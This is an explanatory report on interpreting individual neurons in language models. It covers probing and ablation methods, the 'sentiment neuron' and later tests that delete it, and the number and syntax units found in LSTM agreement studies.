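# Interpreting individual neurons in neural language models

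## What counts as a neuron, and how one is studied

A neural language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word, word fragment or character) in a text. Engineers train it on large amounts of text instead of writing its rules by hand, and training adjusts its millions or billions of numerical weights. For each token, the model computes long lists of numbers, called vectors, and each position in a vector is, loosely speaking, a neuron. Researchers who study individual neurons look for positions whose behaviour a person can name, such as a number that rises on plural nouns or one that changes sign when a verb changes to the past tense.

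Researchers study individual neurons partly for practical reasons. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) lists possible uses that include controlling bias, by finding the neurons relevant to a prediction, and shrinking models, by removing neurons that contribute little. Work on neurons in language models began to pick up around 2015 with recurrent networks and moved on to transformers, the architecture of today's chatbots. Neurons are in different places in the two architectures, and researchers have used the word "neuron" in more than one sense.

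### Where the units sit

A recurrent network works through a text one token at a time and carries its state forward from each step to the next. The variety that matters most here is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which carries two vectors. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give the update in this form:

cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g

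hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The vector c is the memory, and h is the hidden state, which feeds the next layer and the next time step. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication position by position. The vectors f, i and o are gates with values between 0 and 1. Gate f sets how much of each old memory value is kept, i sets how much of the new candidate g enters, and o sets how much of the memory passes into h. Position 300 of the memory therefore has its own three gate values, and a researcher can follow that position through a sentence. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied a model with two LSTM layers of 650 units each, few enough to test every unit in turn.

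A transformer keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block adds to that vector twice. An attention component adds information from other tokens, and an MLP layer then processes each token separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the MLP layer, leaving out minor terms, as

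MLP(x) = g(xW₁)W₂

The weights W₁ turn the token's vector x into a wider hidden vector. The function g is a nonlinearity applied to each hidden value separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The weights W₂ map the result back to the width of the residual stream. Each hidden unit thus has an input side, a pattern in x that raises its value, and an output side, a fixed vector it adds to the residual stream in proportion to that value. Most current models use a gated version, in which each hidden value is the product of two linear projections of x, only one of which passes through the nonlinearity.

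Sajjad and colleagues define a neuron broadly, as the output of a single dimension of any network component. So in the base version of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, the output of a layer has 768 neurons and the output of one attention head has 64. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues also treated any dimension of the model's internal vectors as a neuron in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), an early study of neurons in translation and language models.

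The narrower usage excludes most of these. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for a value immediately after an elementwise nonlinearity, and say "unit" or "dimension" for the rest. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use it for the hidden values of the MLP layer, g(xW₁), before W₂ mixes them. They point out that earlier work on circuits had used the values after W₂ as its neuron baseline. A 2020 finding about "neurons in BERT" and a 2026 finding about "neurons in Llama" may therefore concern different parts of a transformer, so neither automatically supports or refutes the other.

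Under both definitions, a neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given token. Running a model over a corpus gives each neuron a list of activations, one per token, and nearly every method in this field starts from those lists.

### From what a vector contains to which neurons carry it

Researchers also need a concept, which Sajjad and colleagues loosely define as a group of words that share a linguistic property. Their examples include words that end in "ed", gerunds, and names of cities. A person or an automatic tagger has to label the words before a researcher can compare neurons with the concept.

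Researchers usually make that comparison with a probe, a second and much smaller classifier. Belinkov (2021) describes the procedure in *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers record a trained model's internal vectors for a set of labelled words or sentences, then train the probe to predict the label from the vector alone. If the probe does well on new examples, they conclude that the vector contains information about the concept. The model itself does not change. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the totals.

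A probe of this sort tests whether the vector as a whole contains information about tense. Most work up to about 2018 stopped there, and this report follows the survey in calling such work representation-level analysis.

Neuron-level analysis examines which units in the vector carry tense, how many are needed, and whether several carry the same information, so that losing one would make no difference. A probe can reach the same accuracy on two models that differ completely on these points. The survey uses *focused neuron* for a neuron that learns a single concept, and *group neurons* for a set that represents a concept only in combination.

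Sajjad and colleagues sort the searches by where they start and what they return:

- **From a concept to ranked neurons.** The researcher picks past tense, for instance, and orders all the neurons by how strongly each is tied to it. Dalvi and colleagues did this with a linear probe, placing the neurons with the largest weights, positive or negative, at the top.
- **From a neuron to concepts.** The researcher picks a neuron, collects the words on which its activation is highest, and looks for what they have in common.
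- **From neurons to groups of similar neurons.** The researcher compares activation columns and puts together neurons that rise and fall on the same words. No labelled concept is needed, and large groups are a sign of redundancy.

Neuron rankings are approximations. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) note that 768 neurons can be ordered in 768! ways (768 × 767 × … × 1). They add that finding the best subset of a given size is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

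### A two-neuron example

All three searches assume that it makes sense to study single coordinates. A two-neuron model shows why this assumption needs an argument. Suppose neuron 1 tracks grammatical number, with −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and neuron 2 tracks whether the noun names a living thing, with 2 for yes and −2 for no. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units that each mix the old ones, A = (neuron 1 − neuron 2)/√2 and B = (neuron 1 + neuron 2)/√2.

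| Word | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | −1 | 2 | −2.12 | 0.71 |
| car | −1 | −2 | 0.71 | −2.12 |
| dogs | 1 | 2 | −0.71 | 2.12 |
| cars | 1 | −2 | 2.12 | −0.71 |

Before the rotation, neuron 1 separates singular from plural on its own, so a linear probe can give it all the weight and get every word right. After the rotation, a linear probe can still get every word right by adding A and B, because the sum is −1.41 for both singulars and 1.41 for both plurals. Neither unit is enough alone, however. Sorted by unit A, the words are dog, dogs, car, cars. Singular and plural alternate, so the best single cut-off gets only three of the four words right. Unit B has the same problem. The rotation doesn't change how much information the vector contains about grammatical number, but units A and B now tie in a ranking by probe weight, whereas neuron 1 clearly ranked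 first before.

If the next step in the network is linear, nothing in the model's behaviour favours one set of axes over another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a model's input. Applying any invertible transformation M to the embeddings and its inverse M⁻¹ to the weights that follow produces an identical model with totally different coordinates. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) conclude in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* that a single neuron in a two-layer linear network could represent any feature without changing the output.

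An elementwise nonlinearity breaks this symmetry. A ReLU, for example, sets every negative number in the table to zero. In the original axes, neuron 2 then gives 2 for "dog" and "dogs" and 0 for "car" and "cars". In the rotated axes, the pairs (A, B) become (0, 0.71) for "dog", (0, 2.12) for "dogs", (0.71, 0) for "car" and (2.12, 0) for "cars". A later linear step cannot recover neuron 2 from these pairs. It would have to give "dog" and "dogs" the same value, and since they differ only in B, its weight on B must be zero. "Car" and "cars" must also get the same value and differ only in A, so its weight on A must be zero too, and all four words would then get the same value. A probe can still read both concepts from the rotated units, but the network no longer computes the same function, and its later weights cannot simply undo the rotation.

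A basis is privileged when the architecture singles out its coordinates, for example by applying a nonlinearity to each one separately. The hidden units of an MLP layer have a privileged basis. By the same reasoning, so does the memory of an LSTM, because the gates and the tanh act on each position separately. The residual stream of a transformer has no obvious elementwise operation of this kind, and Elhage and colleagues class it as non-privileged, along with word embeddings. This difference is the main argument for the narrow definition of a neuron, and a reason for some caution about treating the 768 outputs of a BERT layer as neurons. But the caution should not be absolute, because Brown and colleagues cite evidence that some unusually large features in transformers do line up with single coordinates of the residual stream.

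Brown and colleagues also tested the argument on a trained network, though it was an image classifier rather than a language model. They randomly rotated the values of one layer just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer, retrained everything after it, and moved on to the next layer. Retraining could not make up for the rotations, which shows that the axes matter. The error rose about as much as it did when they gave the frozen layers random weights. However, the same study found that networks with different random starting weights do not settle on the same axes, even after the best possible matching of their neurons, so a neuron in one model may have no counterpart in another.

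None of this guarantees that a neuron will mean something. According to Elhage and colleagues, a privileged basis only encourages features to align with neurons. If a network stores more features than it has neurons, as their superposition hypothesis proposes, that may work against this alignment.

### Switching neurons off

A probe shows that information is present but, as Belinkov stresses, not that the model uses it to make predictions. Researchers intervene on the model to test whether it does. They can ablate a neuron by replacing its activation with a fixed value, running the rest of the computation as usual, and measuring what changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some dataset.

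The choice of replacement value can change the result. After the ReLU, neuron 1 in the example gives 0 for singular nouns and 1 for plural ones. Zero ablation gives every noun the singular value, so any damage would appear only on plurals, which could wrongly suggest that the neuron has nothing to do with singulars. Mean ablation, with equal numbers of singular and plural nouns, sets the neuron to 0.5, which changes its value equally for both. Zero ablation is simpler, but Arora and colleagues give as its drawback that zero can be an extreme value. If a neuron's activation is normally around 4, setting it to 0 puts the model in a state it never reaches on real text. The mean is not always realistic either, since no noun in the example produces 0.5. Ferrando and colleagues describe a further option, copying in the activation from a different input.

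Researchers also use "ablation" for two different experiments, and Dalvi and colleagues ran both. In one, they left the translation or language model unchanged and zeroed inputs to the probe, keeping only the top or bottom few per cent of the ranked neurons. If the probe still predicts parts of speech from the top neurons but fails with the bottom ones, the ranking has found where the information is. In the other, they zeroed neurons inside the model and measured how much worse it translated or predicted text. Only the second experiment tests whether the model depends on the neurons. A neuron can matter to the probe but not to the model's performance, because a model may encode a property that has little effect on its output.

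A neuron that fails the second test may still contribute to the model's output. Another neuron may carry the same information and hide the effect, and Ferrando and colleagues report that later components sometimes compensate for an intervention, which is known as self-repair. Ablating neurons in groups would catch some of these cases, but there are far too many possible groups to try them all.

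## The sentiment neuron and other early single-unit findings, 2015 to 2017

Between 2015 and 2017, researchers found units (single positions in a network's memory or hidden state) in recurrent networks that seemed to track line length, quotation marks, grammatical constructions and the sentiment of a product review. They found most of these units by looking for patterns in activations, but they found the best-known one, OpenAI's "sentiment neuron", because a probe gave it an unusually large weight. Neither method shows how much of a concept a unit represents, or whether removing the unit would affect the network's performance.

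### Units found by looking

Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character in two texts, Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). They then coloured each character in a passage according to the value of a single memory cell. One cell was high at the start of each line and decayed slowly until the next newline, so its value gave a rough position in the line. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the parentheses after an "if", and one activated more strongly as the code became more deeply indented.

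The quote cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, even though the training procedure passed error signals back through only 100 characters at a time and so never directly trained the network to retain information for longer than that. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on short passages first and then generalise to longer ones.

Karpathy and colleagues also compared the LSTM's predictions with those of a model that uses only the previous 20 characters. The LSTM did clearly better on characters that depend on distant text, such as the carriage return in *War and Peace*, which comes about every 70 characters. On the closing brace in the kernel code, it was only slightly better when the matching brace lay within 20 characters, but its lead grew at longer distances. The network as a whole therefore uses long-range information. Karpathy and colleagues did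 not switch off any of the cells in the pictures, so these results don't show whether the network gets that information from those cells.

The pictures show "several examples" of interpretable cells. The paper gives no rule for choosing them and no count of the cells without a readable pattern, so a reader cannot tell what fraction of cells are interpretable. A picture of one quote cell also doesn't show how many other cells in the network do the same thing. *LSTMVis* (2016), which presents a tool for viewing hidden states, reports such duplication in a network that had learned an artificial language of matched parentheses, nested up to four deep. When the researchers selected text at the deepest level, they found several hidden states that followed the same pattern.

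### Units labelled from their strongest contexts

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, made the inspection more systematic. Their network read image captions through two pathways, one that predicted the next word and one that predicted features of the picture. Each pathway was a gated recurrent unit, a relative of the LSTM with one state vector instead of two. They recorded each unit's activation at every word of every caption, then read the three-word or five-word contexts with the highest activations. The method assumes, as they state, that high activation indicates importance.

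Some of the resulting labels mixed grammar with meaning. One unit in the language pathway responded most strongly to a vehicle followed by a verb of movement, as in "other cars driving" and "watches cars racing". Another responded to animals poking or sticking their heads somewhere. A search starting from a fixed list of concepts, such as parts of speech, would probably have missed both.

Kádár and colleagues also checked whether units encoded more than the identity of nearby words. They trained a classifier to predict each word's grammatical function from both the activations and the surrounding words, so a unit would tend to get a large weight only if it added information the words did not. For one unit they found this way, the 20 contexts that activated it most strongly all shared the same construction of a preposition, a determiner and an object related to the outdoors.

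Selection affects both the activation plots and the lists of top contexts. To plot activations through whole captions, Kádár and colleagues "searched for interesting hidden units" and used only captions in which the unit's activation was in its top tenth. In a sample of 260,000 words, roughly the size they used in a later version of the study, a list of 20 contexts covers fewer than one word in ten thousand. A unit that responds most strongly to moving cars might respond half as strongly to hundreds of unrelated phrases, none of which would reach the list. Researchers later found cases where top examples mislead in this way.

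The later version, which Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017) published in a journal under the same title, replaced the lists with a score that uses a unit's whole range of activations. (Sajjad and colleagues credit the five-word contexts to the journal article, but they come from the 2016 preprint.) Kádár and colleagues divided each unit's activations into 20 equally full bins and computed the mutual information between the bin A and the context C:

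I(A; C) = Σ p(a, c) log [p(a, c) / (p(a) p(c))]

The sum runs over all bins a and contexts c. The score is zero if the context doesn't help predict the bin, and it rises as the context becomes more informative. A context could be a sequence of words or of grammatical labels. Kádár and colleagues compared the median scores of the two pathways. Relative to the image pathway, the language pathway scored much higher on grammatical sequences than on word sequences. A median describes the typical unit, so this is better evidence about the network than a list of hand-picked examples.

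They also used the score to choose which units to show. In the language pathway, unit 735 had the highest score for sequences of three grammatical labels, and its top contexts included "man carrying a" and "person rides a". They still described what the unit does by reading its top five contexts.

### A model of Amazon reviews

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) wanted to know whether a language model could learn a good representation of sentiment without sentiment labels. They were not looking for interpretable units. They suspected that earlier attempts had done poorly partly because researchers had trained models on novels and then tested them on reviews, so they trained theirs on 82 million Amazon reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text.

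The model was a multiplicative LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units. In this LSTM variant, the current input also changes how the previous state feeds into the next one. The model processed text one byte at a time (one character in plain English text) and predicted the next byte. Training took about a month on four graphics processors.

To test what the model had learned, Radford and colleagues ran each labelled review through it, took the memory vector after the last character, and applied tanh to bring each of the 4,096 values between −1 and 1. They then trained a logistic regression, a type of linear probe, to predict the label from those values. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, the probe reached 91.8 per cent accuracy. The previous best was 90.2 per cent, from an ensemble of 30 models.

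OpenAI's blog post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the probe matched one earlier neural network with 11 labelled examples and the ensemble with 232. Both earlier systems had trained on 6,920 examples.

This efficiency was a clue to how the model stored sentiment. Radford and colleagues had trained the probe with an L1 penalty, which adds a term to the loss proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero and reduces the number of examples a probe needs when most of its inputs are irrelevant. Radford and colleagues looked at the remaining weights and found that one unit dominated.

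On IMDB film reviews, the unit's final values formed two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A cut-off on this value classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a probe on all 4,096 units. A strong supervised system based on word sequences scored 91.87 per cent, and the best system of the time scored 94.09 per cent. Within a review, the unit's value rose and fell with the sentiment of the passage the model was reading. According to OpenAI's post, it also shifted at the ends of sentences. In "about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end, although "in the film" is neutral.

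Radford and colleagues also generated reviews with the model while setting the unit to 1 or −1 at every step. At 1, the model produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!" At −1, it produced complaints about broken or ill-fitting products. Setting the unit did not fully control sentiment, since one of the negative samples begins "Great little item" before describing a fault.

The representation worked less well on Yelp reviews of businesses. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and rose only slightly more than one percentage point as the number of labels grew ten-thousandfold. With all the data it reached 95.22 per cent, slightly below a linear classifier that used common word sequences. Radford and colleagues suggest that the model learned little about hospitality or location because it was trained on Amazon product reviews.

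"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" leaves open why one unit came to track sentiment so closely. It suggests that sentiment may greatly help in predicting the next characters of a review. Another possible explanation is the privileged-basis argument, that an LSTM's elementwise gates encourage features to line up with single units.

### Predicting, influencing and containing sentiment

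The name "sentiment neuron" does not distinguish between three claims that need different evidence. The most modest claim is that the unit predicts sentiment, which the cut-off result on IMDB directly supports.

Radford and colleagues appropriately tested the causal claim that the unit influences generation by intervening on the running model. Their evidence is thin, however, because they printed samples without scoring them and did not overwrite other units for comparison. They also held the unit at an extreme value throughout each text, which may never happen when the model reads real reviews. The samples make a good case that changing the unit's value changes what the model writes, but they do not show that the model needs the unit, because Radford and colleagues never removed it.

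Radford and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that "almost all" of the model's information about sentiment is in a single unit. They infer this from the gap of only 0.58 points between using that unit alone and using all 4,096. But the gap would be just as small if the other 4,095 units contained a second copy of the information. Ruling that out requires testing those units without the sentiment neuron.

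### Why an L1 penalty can single out one unit

The L1 penalty that exposed the sentiment neuron also makes such copies hard to see. Suppose units A and B both track sentiment perfectly. Unit A outputs 1 on positive reviews and −1 on negative ones, and unit B outputs 0.9 and −0.9. Suppose also that the probe needs a weighted total of 2 on positive reviews and −2 on negative ones. Many pairs of weights would do, including these three:

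| Weight on A | Weight on B | Total on a positive review | L1 cost (sum of absolute weights) | L2 cost (sum of squared weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.10 | 0.99 | 2 | 2.10 | 2.21 |
| 0 | 2.22 | 2 | 2.22 | 4.94 |

All three probes make identical predictions, so only the penalty distinguishes them. The L1 penalty favours the first row, where unit B gets a weight of exactly zero even though it separates the reviews as perfectly as unit A and differs only in having a slightly smaller range. The L2 penalty favours the second row, which spreads the weight almost evenly. A researcher who plotted the L1 weights would see one spike and might conclude that only unit A encodes sentiment.

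If the two units were identical, the L1 penalty would be 2 however the weight was split between them. Zou and Hastie (2005) prove this for linear regression in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. They also note that when a group of inputs is highly correlated, the L1 method tends to pick one and "does not care which one is selected". Their remedy, the elastic net, adds the L1 and L2 penalties, and researchers later used it to rank neurons.

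This does not affect the 92.30 per cent accuracy that the sentiment neuron achieves alone, because that figure comes from a cut-off on one unit, not from a comparison of weights. But the penalty can make it seem that no other unit predicts sentiment as well. In the example, deleting unit A and retraining the probe reveals unit B, because the probe then relies on unit B and its accuracy does not change.

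### Deleting the sentiment neuron

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, ran this test on the model that Radford and colleagues released. They trained logistic regressions on four sets of reviews, using all the units, all except the sentiment neuron, or the sentiment neuron alone. The table gives the accuracy of each regression in per cent.

| Units available to the probe | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
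|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points. On the Treebank, accuracy rose by 0.11 points, which Donnelly and Roegiest take as a sign that the unit interferes, though a difference that small on a single split may well be noise. The unit alone (bottom row) came within a point of the full set on IMDB, where Radford and colleagues had made their comparison, but fell about three points short on the other three datasets. On the Treebank, that means roughly 40 per cent more errors. IMDB was the most favourable of the four datasets for testing the unit, and its reviews are about ten times as long as the texts in the others.

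Donnelly and Roegiest also trained a probe on each unit separately and found others that performed nearly as well as the sentiment neuron. They then removed units in order of their weight in the full probe, starting with the largest, and retrained. Accuracy on the Treebank did not fall to the level of the sentiment neuron alone until only about 100 of the 4,096 units remained. They also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets outperformed the sentiment neuron. A random set of 100 has only about a 2.4 per cent chance of including the sentiment neuron itself, so its presence cannot explain the result.

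They conclude that a meaningful amount of information about sentiment lies outside the unit, and the deletion results support this. The comparison with random sets is weaker evidence against the unit's importance than it seems, because it compares 100 numbers with one. If it takes dozens of ordinary units to match the sentiment unit, that unit is still exceptional.

When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the model from scratch, they again found a strongly predictive unit, but with the opposite sign, so that high values meant negative sentiment. How much one unit stands out, however, depends on how researchers read the model's memory vector. When Donnelly and Roegiest averaged the vector over the whole text instead of taking its final value, more units received large weights.

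The final value has another weakness, which affects the whole vector as well as the single unit. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the Treebank, the accuracy of the probe on all units dropped from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent. One added word made little difference to the long IMDB reviews, but ten lowered accuracy to 50.30 per cent. The accuracy of probes on the averaged vector barely changed. The final state therefore reflects the most recent sentiment more than the text's overall sentiment, which fits Radford and colleagues' description of the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment.

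Of the three claims, the one about prediction still holds. The claim that sentiment resides in the unit is false if it means that the rest of the network lacks the information. A weaker version holds, that the unit is an unusually compact summary of information the network also stores elsewhere. Donnelly and Roegiest did not test the claim about generation, because they deleted inputs to a probe and did not change the language model. A probe that is retrained after each deletion can learn to use the remaining copies, but the language model's weights are fixed and might depend heavily on the one unit. Testing this would require removing the unit while the model generates text and scoring the results.

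Researchers have since run experiments of this kind on transformers, mostly with directions, which are weighted combinations of many coordinates, instead of units. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction captures most of the sentiment information in a range of models, and that intervening on it affects their behaviour. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing a positive-to-negative direction from three large language models lowered accuracy on sentiment by between 5 and 37 percentage points, while removing random directions of the same size lowered it by at most 0.88.

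Small sets of neurons can still matter in these models. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) ranked the hidden units of each MLP layer by their contribution to an emotion and set the top-ranked units to zero. Zeroing two to four units per layer sharply reduced the model's internal score for that emotion, and zeroing up to 128 per layer reduced it little further. The score measures how far the model's vectors point in the emotion's direction, not how emotional its text is.

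## Number and syntax units in an LSTM language model, 2019

To study how an LSTM language model tracks grammatical number, Lakretz and colleagues switched off each of its units in turn and measured how often the model then chose the wrong verb form. Two units had an unusually large effect. Radford and colleagues never tested their sentiment neuron by removing it from the running model. Lakretz and colleagues also explained how the two units store grammatical number and which other unit helps control them, and this is still the most complete account of a mechanism in this line of work.

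### The agreement task

An English verb in the present tense agrees in number with its subject, as in "the boy greets" and "the boys greet". In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", a model that relied on the noun closest to the verb, "cars", would wrongly predict "greet". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used agreement to test whether recurrent networks learn syntax, because linguists commonly treat it as evidence that sentences have a hierarchical structure. The tester gives the model the sentence up to the verb and compares the probabilities of the two verb forms. The model scores a point if the correct form is more probable, so random guessing would average 50 per cent.

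Lakretz and colleagues used a model from *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018). Gulordava and colleagues had trained it to predict the next word of Wikipedia text, with no special training on agreement. They found that such networks beat strong baselines on agreement in four languages, even in nonsense sentences, where the subject's meaning gives no clue to the verb.

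Lakretz and colleagues tested the model on sentences from real text collected by Linzen and colleagues, and on seven templates of their own. The simplest template gives sentences like "the boy greets the guy". The others put adverbs, a name or a second noun between subject and verb. The researchers generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural, so they could compare sets that differed only in number.

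### Two units that carry number

They then fixed the activation of each of the 1,300 units at zero, one at a time, and repeated the tests. Units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, had by far the largest effects. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent.

| Start of sentence | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
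| the boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| the boys near Pat | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| (sentences from real text) | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Removing unit 776 made subject-verb agreement worse only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 only when it was singular, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. Removing either one had little effect on short sentences such as "the boy greets". Removing the singular unit also had little effect on real text, and they give this as a reason for using controlled sentences as well.

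As in the two-neuron example, zero ablation may make the two units' roles look more separate than they are. The singular unit stores a clearly negative value after a singular subject and a value near zero after a plural one, so setting it to zero could hardly affect plural sentences, whatever the unit contributes there. The damage in the table still shows that the model depends on these two units when the intervening noun differs in number from the subject.

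### One sentence through the gates

For a single unit, the LSTM update involves only ordinary numbers:

cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ)

As before, c is the memory, g the candidate value and h the output, and f, i and o are the forget, input and output gates. The next table shows the singular unit's values as the network reads "the boy near the cars greets the guy". The numbers are idealised, but they follow the pattern that Lakretz and colleagues describe.

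| Word | Forget gate f | Input gate i | Candidate g | Memory c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.90 |
| near | 1 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −1.14 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.14 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −1.14 |
| greets | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.14 |
| the | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At "boy", the forget gate erases the old memory and the input gate admits the new value. At "cars", the candidate value is positive because the noun is plural, but the input gate multiplies it by zero and the forget gate keeps the memory at −1.14. If the gates had the same values at "cars" as at "boy", the memory would become 0.9 and the unit would favour "greet".

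The model has to predict the verb right after reading "cars", so the output gate opens at that word and h becomes tanh(−1.14), or −0.81. The unit has negative weights to singular verbs and positive weights to plural verbs. If these were −2 and 2, the unit would add 1.63 to the score of "greets" and subtract 1.63 from the score of "greet". After the verb, the forget gate closes and clears the memory for the next subject.

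Averaged over many sentences, the real gates behaved much like this. The input gate was still partly open on the word after the subject, which is why the table has 0.3 at "near". Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this delay in closing helps with compound nouns such as "the boy scouts", where the second noun determines the number. The plural unit works the same way, except that its input gate opens for plural subjects.

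### Short-distance agreement

The model still handled short sentences after losing either unit, so it had to have another source of number information. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from all units other than these two, as the model read the subject. They then applied the classifier at later words in sentences whose second noun differed in number from the subject. On a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every answer is reversed, the score stayed fairly high for several words, then fell to about 0 at the second noun. The other units therefore encode the number of the latest noun.

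Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these short-range units by their output weights, which separate singular from plural verbs. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten did. They also noticed that the two long-range units almost always had the right number even when the model chose the wrong verb. The short-range units may therefore cause some of the model's mistakes, but the study did not test this explanation.

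A probe that ignores units 776 and 988 can still find grammatical number in the network, much as Donnelly and Roegiest's probes found sentiment without the sentiment neuron. But without those two units, the model fails on the hard sentences, because by the time it reaches the verb, the other units encode the number of the wrong noun.

### A unit that follows the structure of the sentence

The gates have to open and close at the right words, which depend on where the subject phrase ends and the verb begins. To find units that might control the gates, Lakretz and colleagues looked for ones that tracked syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at a given word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth climbs to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are", after the long subject phrase ends. Depth tends to increase with position in the sentence, so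 a regression could predict it well from position alone. To prevent this, they selected 4,033 words for which depth and position were uncorrelated.

A linear regression on all the units explained 85 per cent of the variance in depth on held-out data. Lakretz and colleagues labelled the few units with exceptionally large weights "syntax units". Correlated inputs make such weights hard to interpret, so the researchers also removed these units from the model as a group. Accuracy fell significantly in four of the five tests with an intervening noun, and the drop in the fifth narrowly missed significance.

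The researchers could interpret the activity pattern of only one syntax unit, number 1150. Its activity rises from the subject to the verb and drops abruptly afterwards, even if a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its weights to the forget gates of the two number units are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, so the number units keep the number of "boy" when the model reads "cars". When it turns negative after the verb, it pushes the gates the other way.

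The claim that unit 1150 controls the number units' gates is the least secure part of the account, because it rests on weights and timing. Lakretz and colleagues report no experiment in which they changed unit 1150 alone and measured the effect on the gates. Their ablation search covered every unit, and 1150 was not one of the two that stood out. If it alone controlled the gates, removing it should have hurt performance about as much as removing both number units, so other units probably help to set them.

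### Syntax or surface heuristics

Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the network has "to some extent" learned to build and use syntactic structure. Other researchers had suggested that LSTMs succeed at agreement partly through a simple rule, such as carrying the number of the first noun forward to the verb. The accuracies in the ablation table can't distinguish between these explanations, because the subject is the first noun in all seven templates and the simple rule would always give the right answer. Unit 1150 is better evidence for syntax because it stays active past the verb of a relative clause, where a rule that ended at the next verb would stop.

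*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up on Italian, adds a more direct test. It used sentences with two clauses in a row, such as "the son says that the friend next to the boy knows". The main number unit returned to its baseline after "says" and then encoded the number of "friend". The model made almost no errors on the second verb, even when the two subjects differed in number and a rule that always used the sentence's first noun would have failed.

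Mitchell and Bowers (2020) raise a different objection in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*. They found that recurrent networks also learn agreement in unnatural sentence structures, with weights that overlap substantially with those for natural ones. They argue that what the networks learn is therefore unlike human knowledge of language. This counts against treating the English model's success as a sign that it learned grammar as people do, since a network that can learn almost any regular pattern would also learn the English one. It doesn't show that the English model ignores structure.

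### Replication and nested sentences

To check whether the 1,300-unit English network was a special case, Lakretz and colleagues also examined 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. Removing a single unit did not reduce accuracy to chance in any of them, so they ranked the units by their individual effects and removed them cumulatively, starting with the largest effect. On sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun between the subject and the verb, average accuracy reached chance after two units were removed, and every model was at chance by the third. As they removed more units, accuracy fell to about 10 per cent. The models were then nearly always choosing the singular verb, a default that the few top-ranked units had mainly served to override.

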